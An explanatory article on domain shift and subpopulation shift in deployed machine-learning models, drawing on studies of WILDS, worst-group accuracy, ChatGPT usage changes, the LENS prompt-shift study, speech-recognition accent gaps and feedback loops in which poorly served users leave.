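# Domain Shift and Subpopulation Shift in Deployed Models

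## What domain shift and subpopulation shift are

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in testing or in use. Developers usually check a model by splitting their examples at random, training on one part and scoring the model on the other, held-out part. Because the random split makes the two parts alike, the held-out score is a fair estimate of performance only on more data of the same kind. Two forms of shift are especially common in deployed models. In domain shift, the data come from sources that the training set did not include, such as a new hospital, a new country or new users. In subpopulation shift, the sources are the same but their proportions have changed.

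A phone app for diagnosing cassava disease is a clear example. Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019), in *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, trained a model on 2,415 photographs of leaves from experimental fields in Tanzania. Its F-1 score was 0.79 on held-out photographs from the same collection. F-1 combines precision, the share of the model's detections that are right, with recall, the share of diseased leaflets that it finds. The researchers then used a phone to photograph 120 diseased leaves in a field. The score was 0.54 on leaves with pronounced symptoms and 0.26 on leaves with mild symptoms. For pronounced symptoms, nearly all of the drop was in recall, which went from 67.6% to 39.3% while precision stayed above 90%. A farmer using the app would have had few false alarms but many missed infections. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because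 the team wiped the leaves clean and held an umbrella over them in bright sun.

The field images differed from the held-out photographs in two ways: they came from a new source, phones, and they included leaves with mild symptoms. The researchers had left such leaves out of training to test whether a model trained on the clearest cases could recognise early ones.

The problem persists in image models newer than those of 2019. *Landmark Recognition Beyond Curated Benchmarks* (Hudayberdiev, Alikulov et al., 2026) tested a recent image classifier on the monuments of Samarkand. The classifier scored 98.75% on curated photographs and 76.67% on 300 photographs visitors had posted online.

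### Domains and mixtures

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, put both forms of shift into one notation. Each example is a triple $(x, y, d)$: an input $x$, the correct answer or label $y$, and the domain $d$ that the example came from. A domain is a source of data, such as one hospital or one camera, and each has its own fixed distribution $P_d$. The training data and the test data are then two mixtures of the same list of domains:

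$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weights $q_d$ are the domains' shares and add up to 1. The training domains are those with $q_d^{\text{train}} > 0$, and the test domains are those with $q_d^{\text{test}} > 0$. Only the weights can shift, because each $P_d$ is fixed in this notation. A hospital that replaces its scanner therefore counts as a new domain from that day on.

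Domain generalisation is the task of coping with domain shift. The training and test domains do not overlap, and the usual aim is a low average error on the test data. For example, one WILDS task is to find tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. This would be hopeless if the new hospital could be arbitrarily different, so we have to assume that the domains resemble one another and that the variation among the training hospitals, such as in how they stain their slides, is some guide to how the new hospital will differ.

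In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in the training data, but in a different proportion, and the usual aim is to keep error low on the domain where the model performs worst. The benchmark's developers, writing for the Stanford AI Lab, give the example of a toxic comment filter that can do well on average and still flag harmless comments because they mention Black people. The training data contained such comments, but too few to affect the average much.

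Researchers usually measure average error on new domains and worst-case error on known domains, but these pairings are not required. For their product review task, Koh and colleagues test the model on reviewers absent from training and report accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers, because the average can hide failures for a tenth of new users.

Many real problems combine both kinds of shift. Another WILDS task is to classify land use from satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. The domain shift comes from testing on new years. There is also subpopulation shift, because the same regions appear in both periods but with very unequal numbers of images. A standard model correctly classified 55.3% of the later images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

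Domain shift and subpopulation shift are hard to distinguish when a training domain is very rare. If a domain has a training weight of 0.0001, a later rise in its share is subpopulation shift by definition, because the weight is above zero. But a training set of 5,000 examples would contain, on average, half an example from that domain, and would have about a 61% chance of containing none, so the domain is effectively new to the model. It is more useful to ask whether training included enough examples of a domain to learn from, which is a matter of degree.

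Authors also define the two terms differently. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of training methods, divides subpopulation shift into four types. One type covers attributes (properties of an example other than its label, such as the background of a photograph) with no training data. That type is domain shift under the WILDS definition. The mild cassava symptoms would fall under either term, depending on the definition. Comparing two published results therefore requires checking which groups each training set contained, whatever the shift is called.

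### Averages, groups and the worst mix

Suppose a model is right 94% of the time for one group of users and 60% of the time for another. If the second group makes up 5% of the traffic, average accuracy is

$$0.95 \times 94 + 0.05 \times 60 = 92.3\%$$

If the second group's share grows to 30%, the average falls to $0.70 \times 94 + 0.30 \times 60 = 83.8\%$, even though the model has not changed and each user gets the same quality of answer as before. The average can also stay the same while the model gets worse. If the model drops to 93% and 58% on the two groups while the second group's share shrinks to 2%, the average is 92.3% again, and a dashboard that tracks only the average would show no change.

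Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, here 60%. Its main advantage is that it stays at 60% whatever the mix of groups. In practice it can be far below the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in training but may not hold in use. A standard image model reached 97.3% average accuracy on test data and 60.0% on its worst group. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training examples.

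Standard training leads to gaps like this for a simple reason. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the default method, picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. Every example counts equally, so each group counts in proportion to its share of the data. At a 95/5 mix, a one-point gain for the large group counts as much as a 19-point gain for the small one. When a model cannot do equally well on both groups, ERM favors the large group and does worse on the small one.

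A developer who does not know the future mix might want to be safe against all of them. That sounds like an enormous demand, since there are infinitely many mixes, but it comes down to a short list. Write $R_g(\theta)$ for the expected loss on group $g$, which is called the group's risk. Then

$$\max_{q} \sum_g q_g R_g(\theta) = \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

where $q$ ranges over all possible mixes. The left side is a weighted average of the group risks, and a weighted average can never exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. It does reach the largest number when all the weight is on that group. The worst mix therefore consists of the worst group alone. Since the two sides are equal for every $\theta$, the model that minimises one also minimises the other. Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument in the language of linear programming, where the optimum sits at a corner of the set of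 mixes, and Yang and colleagues take the equivalence as their definition of the goal.

The result allows for a mix in which all the traffic comes from the worst group, but few applications will ever have such a mix. If a developer has good reason to think that the weaker group will stay below 30% of traffic, the worst case in the example above is 83.8% average accuracy, not 60%. A high average doesn't help the people in the weaker group, though, and worst-group accuracy is the right measure if the aim is to serve them.

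The guarantee also covers only mixtures of groups that the developer already has. In *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026) prove a similar guarantee for principal component analysis, which compresses data into a few directions. Directions that are optimal for the worst training domain are also worst-case optimal for any new domain whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the training ones. The theorem doesn't cover new domains outside that set. Their experiment on measurements from climate regions is still mildly encouraging. Across 20 ways of dividing the regions, one worst-case variant improved the worst result on unseen regions by a median of 16.6% and lowered average performance on the training regions by a median of 7.5%.

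Finally, the argument requires a score that is an average over examples, such as loss or accuracy. It can fail for AUC, a common score in medicine, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the model scores positives at 0.9 and negatives at 0.8 in one group, and positives at 0.2 and negatives at 0.1 in another group with the same proportion of positives. The ranking within each group is perfect, so each group's AUC is 1. In an even mix of the two groups, a quarter of the positive-negative pairs combine a positive from the second group with a negative from the first. The model ranks all of these pairs wrongly, so AUC drops to 0.75, which testing each group separately would not reveal.

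### Covariate, label and concept shift

In an older vocabulary, shifts are named for which part of the relation between input and label changes, without reference to domains. This vocabulary developed through Shimodaira's 2000 work on covariate shift, a 2009 volume on dataset shift edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, and a 2012 paper in which Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terms. The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factored as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and the standard names correspond to these factors.

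In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the right answer for a given input, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. *A Preliminary Smartphone-Based IMU System for Walking, Running, and Cycling Recognition* describes an app that infers activity from a phone's motion sensors. The app was right in all 59 trials with the phone in the hand, as in training, but did much worse with the phone carried like a briefcase, even though the activities were the same. The test was small, and it only roughly fits the definition of covariate shift, since a given sensor trace might come from a different activity once the phone hangs from an arm.

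In label shift, the class frequencies, $P(y)$, change, but the examples within each class look the same as before. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a screening model tested on two such populations. About 21% of the eyes in its internal test set were normal, compared with 51% of the 68 cases at a clinic. A model tuned to the test set's frequencies will find too much disease at the clinic. Bayes' rule can correct for this. Suppose a simple healthy-or-diseased classifier gives an eye a 50% probability of disease under the old frequencies. Multiplying the odds of disease by $(0.49/0.79)/(0.51/0.21)$, about 0.26, lowers that probability to about 20%. The retinal model was only 64.7% accurate at the clinic, which the researchers attributed less to label shift than to a faulty split that had left photographs of the same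 patient in both the training and test sets.

In concept shift, the relation $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. Hospital records are prone to this. Kopanitsa (2026) points out in *Validation is not enough* that a change in how doctors order tests can alter what a missing result means. If doctors order a test only when they are worried, a missing result is a good sign. Once they order it for everyone, a missing result may mean only that the laboratory is late. Kopanitsa followed four clinical systems after release, and none maintained its validation performance.

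The three kinds of shift differ greatly in how far a developer can repair them without new labels. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that decline to answer when unsure, simulates both ends of the range with an assistant that receives some requests outside its remit. When such requests rose to 30% of traffic, a form of label shift, the precision of an unadjusted system fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the true new frequencies restored it to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not correct for concept shift when the inputs stayed the same, because there was no change in the inputs to adjust for.

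A subpopulation shift can also be a label, covariate or concept shift, depending on how the groups are defined and what the model receives as input. If the groups are the labels, a change in their weights is label shift. If the groups are regions that the model can identify from the input, it is covariate shift. A change in weights can even produce concept shift when nothing within any group has changed. Suppose a search assistant serves British and American users, who ask for "football results" equally often but mean different sports. When 90% of users are British, the British meaning is right nine times in ten, but when only half are British, it is right half the time, so the probability that a given answer is correct has changed for the same query. If the model also receives the user's country as input, the concept shift disappears and only covariate shift remains.

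### Out-of-domain and out-of-distribution

"In-distribution" (ID) describes an evaluation without the shift, and "out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes an evaluation under it. Koh and colleagues use OOD broadly, for both new hospitals and changed subpopulation proportions. "Out-of-domain" is narrower and refers to data from domains absent from training. Many papers use "out-of-distribution" and "out-of-domain" interchangeably.

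A separate line of research uses the term OOD for detecting unusual inputs so that a system can reject them or alert someone. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), for example, compares detection tools by how reliably and quickly they detect a shift. Neither measure assesses whether a model's answers are correct. A perfect detector would flag every photograph from the cassava field without diagnosing any of them, while a robust classifier would diagnose them correctly without having to detect that they were unusual. For some inputs, such as a request that fits none of a banking assistant's categories, only detection makes sense.

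Under domain shift, a model can make more errors and also give confidence scores that are a poor guide to which predictions are correct. *From Benchmark to Deployment* (2026) tests a fabric classifier on archive photographs with rulers and framing that were absent from its training images. Accuracy was 58.0%, and a factory that wanted 95% of the predictions it accepted without review to be correct could have accepted only 1.6% of the swatches that way. Using more varied training images and averaging over several crops of each photograph raised accuracy to 72.8% and the share that needed no review to 32.7%. The second gain was much larger for the factory, and reporting only accuracy would have left it out.

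## How new users, places and times change what an application receives

Shift has five main causes in an application that people use directly: new people start using it, the mix of users changes, it spreads to other regions, existing users change what they ask for, and real users write messages unlike the prompts developers tested. The application can also cause shift itself, which the next section covers. Whether each cause produces domain shift or subpopulation shift depends mostly on what the training data contained.

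| Route | Kind of shift |
|---|---|
| New users | Domain shift if each person counts as a domain; subpopulation shift if training covered enough people like them |
| Changed mix of users | Subpopulation shift |
| Other regions, languages and dialects | Domain shift where training had few or no examples; otherwise subpopulation shift |
| Changing habits | Subpopulation shift when familiar requests change in proportion; domain shift when new kinds of request appear |
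| Real people in place of test prompts | Domain shift between the test and actual use |

### How ChatGPT's users have changed

ChatGPT is a well-documented case because OpenAI publishes statistics on who uses it and for what. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that, among active users whose first names were typically masculine or feminine, about 80% had masculine names in the first months after the launch in November 2022, and 48% did by June 2025. Women were among the users from the start, so a model trained on data from those first months would face subpopulation shift, with women going from about a fifth of the data to about half of the traffic.

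Users' habits also changed. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages related to paid work fell from 47% to 27%. The daily number of work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million, but other messages grew eightfold. Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the drop in share to changes within each cohort, meaning people who joined at around the same time, rather than to newcomers being less interested in work. A developer who reweighted old conversations to match the new mix of sign-up dates would therefore have missed most of the shift.

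According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users, and relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users. Languages like these are good candidates for domain shift in practice, since a fine-tuning set from 2023 might hold only a handful of examples in them. OpenAI also found that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as in their first 28 days. This count is cumulative and can't fall, so it is limited evidence of changing habits. Messages per day, which can fall, rose 50% over the same six months.

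The global mix can also hide changes within a single country. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year in France and Czechia, but fell in some Southeast Asian countries, such as Singapore. Requests to make or analyse images and other media reached 7.8% of messages worldwide and over 10% in Brazil and Colombia after the release of a new image model in April 2026.

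OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI warns that it likely underrepresents business and technical use, which makes it a weaker guide for anyone building a workplace tool. More importantly, usage statistics measure how much of the usage comes from each group, not how well the model serves that group. ChatGPT's underlying models also changed several times over the period. Measuring how a change in users affects the quality of answers requires holding the model fixed while varying the users.

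### The LENS study

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, ran such an experiment. Their framework, LENS, draws on WildChat, a collection of a million requests that members of the public sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free access in exchange for permission to use their conversations, and they recorded the time and IP address of each request. Seegmiller and Preum kept the English conversations, removed repeated prompts and used only the first message and first reply of each. That left 479,000 pairs, which they divided in three ways:

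- **Time:** twelve consecutive periods with equal numbers of prompts, which the paper calls months.
- **User group:** eight groups defined by when a user first appeared (early, medium or late) and how many prompts the user sent per day (low, medium or high). Late users with low volume sent too few prompts to include.
- **Geography:** California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Paris, Moscow, Krasnodar Krai and Tokyo, with location inferred from the IP address.

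Each test compares two models that start from the same base. Suppose the target users are in California. One model trains on prompts from Tokyo and learns to imitate the OpenAI replies to them. The other, the "oracle", trains on the same number of prompts from California. Both then answer 100 Californian prompts that were in neither training set, and GPT-4o judges which answer is better or declares a tie. The Tokyo model's loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the oracle wins.

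There were 192 such pairings of training data and target: 64 for time, 56 for user group and 72 for geography. They used 27 distinct training sets, each with 10,000 prompts, or 5,000 for geography. Fine-tuning three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set produced 81 models and allowed 57,600 comparisons with oracles. The paper's figure of 4.68 million training prompts counts each training set once for every pairing and base model that uses it.

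To measure how far apart two sets of prompts are, Seegmiller and Preum mainly rely on MAUVE, a score that Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021 for comparing machine-written text with human text. It first turns every prompt into a vector, in this case using the language model's own internal states, and sorts the vectors into clusters. Each set of prompts then becomes a histogram that gives the share of prompts in each cluster. Call the two histograms $P$ and $Q$. The usual measure of the difference between histograms is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

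$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{R_i}$$

This is zero when the two are identical, but infinite if $P$ has prompts in a cluster where $R$ has none. MAUVE avoids the problem by comparing $P$ and $Q$ with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$, instead of with each other. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, the points

$$\left(e^{-c\,\text{KL}(Q \| R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\text{KL}(P \| R_\lambda)}\right)$$

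trace a curve, where $c$ is a fixed scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under it. Identical histograms score 1, and histograms with almost no clusters in common score close to 0.

The table gives the averages over the three base models. The win, loss and tie rates are for the model that did not train on the target's data, and they add up to only 97 or 98%.

| What differs | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
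|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.96 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Geography | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Model size made no visible difference across user groups. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 89% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family lost 88% of the time. For shifts over time, both the measured shift and the loss rate tended to grow with the gap between training and use.

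Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts to see how they differed. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit instructions about format, while earlier ones were more casual. High-volume users often filled in a template, while low-volume users asked for more varied things. The sample is small and the researchers chose pairs that would show the contrast, so these observations are best treated as hypotheses.

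### What the loss rates mean

The paper's abstract describes "large performance drops (73% average loss)", where 73% is the average share of comparisons that the model lost. The study doesn't measure how much quality fell. A model whose answers were always slightly worse than the oracle's could lose every comparison.

A loss rate should also be compared with what two equally good models would produce. At the tie rate seen on the time axis, each would lose about 41% of comparisons, so the 44% there is a small disadvantage. Leaving out ties, the oracle won 54% of comparisons across time, 98% across user groups and 99% across regions. Seegmiller and Preum measured MAUVE on random splits but did not report loss rates for them, so their results don't directly show how often one model beats another when no shift separates them.

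The gap between 54% and 98% is strange, because the measured shift is slightly smaller across user groups than over time. Part of the explanation is that the time comparison is a milder test. For a target in month 5, the oracle trains on a random sample from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of its prompts come from month 5. If the other model trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the oracle's prompts come from that same period. In the comparisons across user groups and regions, the oracle trains only on the target's data, and the other model trains on none of it.

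Another likely factor is that the oracle was trained on prompts from the same people who wrote the test prompts. Appendix A of the paper says that the researchers kept only unique prompts and allowed no overlap between the oracle's training data and the test prompts. This removes exact copies, but the appendix describes no filter for near-copies, and they split the data by prompt, not by person. One template from a high-volume user, which asked for a short reply to a message with no introduction, turned up several times in the researchers' small manual sample. If 50 variants of a template are in the oracle's training set and one is in the test, the oracle has been trained on nearly the same prompt and the other model hasn't. The same problem occurs when photographs of one patient are in both training and test sets. It affects the time axis less, since someone who used the service for several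 months could appear in both models' training data.

Templates from heavy users can't be the whole explanation, though. Two of the eight user groups are low-volume, and the oracle should have had much less of an advantage on them. But loss rates across user groups had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, most of which could be sampling noise from using 100 prompts per comparison. The low-volume groups' loss rates therefore cannot have been far below the rest. Low-volume users may also have resubmitted edited versions of their own prompts. Keeping each person's prompts on one side of the split and seeing how far the 87% falls would settle the question.

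The geography result probably has the same weakness, only worse. Five of the nine regions are American states, and pairings between them make up 20 of the 72. The average MAUVE score across all pairings is 0.05, so those 20 can average no more than 0.19, even if every other pairing scored zero. It is more plausible that a few prolific people dominate each state's sample than that regional culture makes English prompts from Michigan and Pennsylvania so different. The paper's examples fit this explanation, since both of the Pennsylvania prompts it prints are requests to "write a script about" college sports.

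MAUVE is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. The model trained on Tokyo prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.54 against California, the same as the average on the time axis, but its average loss rate was 77%, compared with 44% on the time axis. A team using MAUVE for drift alarms would have rated the two shifts as equally serious.

LENS used every user group and region both as a target and as a mismatched training set, so the losing models can't just have been worse in general. Training on data from the people an application serves still seems to help, at least for small models fine-tuned on a few thousand prompts. A company that fine-tunes a support chatbot on its first customers is in roughly this position. The result is much weaker evidence about a general assistant trained on a broad mix of data, because LENS did not test models trained on several groups at once. LENS also excluded non-English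 prompts, though its filter missed at least one French prompt from Paris, so it provides almost no evidence about the language shift in the ChatGPT figures.

### Accents and dialects

Speech recognition gives cleaner evidence of differences between users, because researchers can ask different people to say the same words and count the mistakes. The standard score is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

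Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the system substitutes, deletes and inserts, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems made roughly twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers.

Newer systems show the same disparity. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine openly available models, five of which use a pretrained language model to turn sound into text. One of their datasets, Fair-Speech, has about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models. In eight of them, the confidence intervals for Black and White speakers did not overlap.

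Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate model overall on Fair-Speech, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had rates of 10.3% and 9.4%. Whisper looks much fairer by the ratio of its two rates, but a Black user would still get fewer errors from Qwen. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap. A gap like Qwen's also makes the overall error rate depend on the mix of users. If an application had only these two groups and the share of speech from Black users rose from 10% to 40%, Qwen's overall error rate would rise from 3.4% to 5.1%.

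Upgrading a model can lower its overall error rate but raise it for one group of users. On Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection of read speech, Whisper-large-v3 had an overall error rate of 11.0%, compared with 12.6% for Whisper-medium. On Indian-accented speech, however, its error rate was 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for Whisper-medium. About half of Whisper-large-v3's errors on this speech were inserted words, many of them in loops where the model repeated a phrase. Some errors changed the meaning entirely, as when "grow sea monkeys" was transcribed as "go and see what happens". A developer who compared only the overall error rates would have switched to the larger model and made the product worse for users with Indian accents.

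Recording conditions also change how much error rates differ between accents. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest accent gap of the models tested on clean recordings, but with moderate background noise its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% on Indian-accented speech and fell from 4.6% to 3.9% on Canadian-accented speech. Very severe damage to the audio narrowed the relative gaps, but only because the models did badly for everyone.

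The same tests include an example of domain shift. Wav2Vec2-large, an older model trained on the LibriSpeech collection, had an error rate of 1.8% on LibriSpeech's own test set and 32.2% on Fair-Speech, where people recorded themselves on mobile devices. It is less certain whether the other differences reflect domain shift or subpopulation shift. An accent that appeared a thousand times in a model's training data could produce the same error rate as one that never appeared, so the two cases can be distinguished only by checking the training data.

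Reading a fixed sentence aloud tests pronunciation but leaves out a dialect's grammar and word choice, which are what a text-based assistant would receive. There is much less evidence on how these affect models. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that differences between English dialects explain some of the shift between regions in LENS, but they did not test this, and a few prolific users could produce the same pattern. Fair-Speech points to a better design, in which speakers of several dialects write the same request in their own words and researchers compare the assistant's answers. Any difference would then come from how people wrote rather than what they wanted.

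### Real people in place of test prompts

A model can also fail because its developers tested it on prompts that no user would write. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Some got help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

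When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

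Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66 to 73% of the transcripts. Conversations in which the model never named one account for about 26 points of the fall from 95% to under 35%. At least 34 more points were lost because participants left out a relevant condition that the model had named. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were not much better than chance at picking the correct ones.

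Only the earlier loss is distribution shift in the usual sense. The models received fragments instead of complete case descriptions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described a possible brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Training on messages from real patients might help with these problems. It would do less for the larger loss, which depends on how clearly the model presents its conclusion and whether the user believes it.

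Realistic messages also change what counts as a good answer. If the student fully describes his headache, a model should name the likely causes and tell him to seek emergency care. If he writes only that his head really hurts, a good doctor would ask when it started and how quickly it came on. A benchmark of complete case descriptions doesn't test whether a model asks such questions.

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper kinds of test would have revealed the problem. They first scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario where its human users scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than the real ones did, but their accuracy on a given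 scenario was unrelated to people's accuracy on it. Their accuracy in choosing an action was weakly related to people's, but their results were far too consistent, with all ten runs right or all ten wrong in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

The study took place between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Their questions to users might be better, but the models in the study were already capable of far better results than their users achieved, so higher exam scores alone are no reason to expect the gap to close. The participants were also healthy people acting out a script. Someone who is actually ill can notice and report symptoms that a script leaves out, but may also be frightened or in pain, so it is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse.

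## How an application changes its own users and data

An application can change its own data, because people respond to how well it works and because its logs record only what it showed them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour. This is covariate shift when some kinds of people leave or join, and concept shift when the people who remain start to want different things. A fixed test set can't reveal either, because its data stay the same whichever model a developer tests.

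Most of what researchers know about these loops comes from theorems about simplified users and from simulations. According to *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), this is because companies rarely share their data, observation periods are short, and results are hard to reproduce.

### Badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model an application that regularly retrains on data from whoever is still using it. The expected size of group $k$ in the next round is

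$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta^{(t)})\big) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the group's current size, $R_k$ is its risk under the current model, and $b_k$ is the number of new users who join it each round. The retention function $\nu$ gives the share of users who stay, which falls as risk rises.

In their simplest example, two groups want different outputs from a model that must give both the same one. Suppose an app must choose a single answer length for everyone, on a scale from −1 (short) to 1 (long). Group A wants −1, group B wants 1, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the chosen and preferred lengths. ERM chooses the average preference of the current users. Suppose also that 1,000 people join each group every round, and that a share $e^{-x/2}$ of users with loss $x$ stay, which is 61% at a loss of 1. If the groups start with 2,600 and 2,400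 users, the app chooses −0.04, which suits group A slightly better.

| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Loss in A | Loss in B | Share of A staying | Share of B staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | 2,400 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 63% | 58% |
| 1 | 2,640 | 2,397 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 64% | 58% |
| 2 | 2,678 | 2,384 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 64% | 57% |
| 3 | 2,719 | 2,362 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 65% | 56% |
| 4 | 2,765 | 2,332 | 0.84 | 1.18 | 66% | 56% |

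The gap more than doubles in four rounds, from 200 to about 430, even though both groups attract the same number of new users. If this continues, the app eventually gives group A almost exactly what it wants. Group B then has a loss of nearly 4 and shrinks to about 1,157 users, of whom 1,000 have just arrived, while group A keeps growing.

Near an even split, each round multiplies a small gap by

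$$\nu(1) + 2\,|\nu'(1)|$$

where 1 is the loss of both groups when the split is exactly even. The first term is the part of the gap that carries over with the users who stay, and the second comes from the better service that the larger group gets. The balance is stable if the sum is below 1. In this example it is 0.607 + 0.607 = 1.213, so the gap grows by about 21% a round. Hashimoto and colleagues assume less patient users, with retention $e^{-x}$, and the factor is then 1.10. If a fifth of users also leave each round for reasons that have nothing to do with quality, the factor in the app example drops to 0.97 and the gap slowly closes. Turnover of this kind protects the balance because newcomers arrive in equal numbers. An app whose satisfied users stay for years is more exposed.

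The paper's general result covers $K$ groups of equal size with the same risk $R$, and a strongly convex loss, meaning one with at least some minimum curvature everywhere. The balance is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\left(\nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^{\top}\right) > \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{|\nu'(R)|}$$

The matrix $\nabla L$ holds the gradient of each group's risk at the trained model, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall risk, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The left side measures how much a small change in the mix can raise one group's loss. In the app example, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2.6. If a model already serves every group as well as it can, all the gradients are zero and so is the left side. The danger therefore depends on how much improving the model for one group makes it worse for others. An app that could infer each person's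 preferred length from the request would not have this problem.

A convex loss does not guarantee that the balance is stable. If the loss is the absolute distance instead of the squared distance, ERM picks the median preference, which jumps to −1 as soon as group A has a majority, so no retention function can make the balance stable.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classification task in which two groups start with 1,000 users each. One linear classifier can serve both groups well, but the best linear classifier for either group alone is no better than chance on the other. In each round, the share of a group's users who stay equals the model's accuracy on that group. Under ERM, random fluctuations were enough to upset the balance between the groups, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training, which gives extra weight to examples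 with high loss and here needs no group labels, kept accuracy at about 80%.

Their experiment with real people used an autocomplete tool for tweets. They trained ten simple language models, five with ERM and five with worst-case training, on different mixes of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Each crowd worker retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with help from one of the models, then rated the tool and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to estimate retention for each mix, then simulated what would happen in later rounds. Worst-case training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight loss for Standard American English. If those retention rates held, the number of African-American English users would settle at 6.7 times the number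 who arrive each round, compared with 3.3 times under ERM.

Nobody left a service in this experiment, though. The workers typed tweets that the researchers gave them, regardless of their own dialect, and answering "yes" in the survey committed them to nothing. Their comments also suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss was an imperfect measure of what would make them stay.

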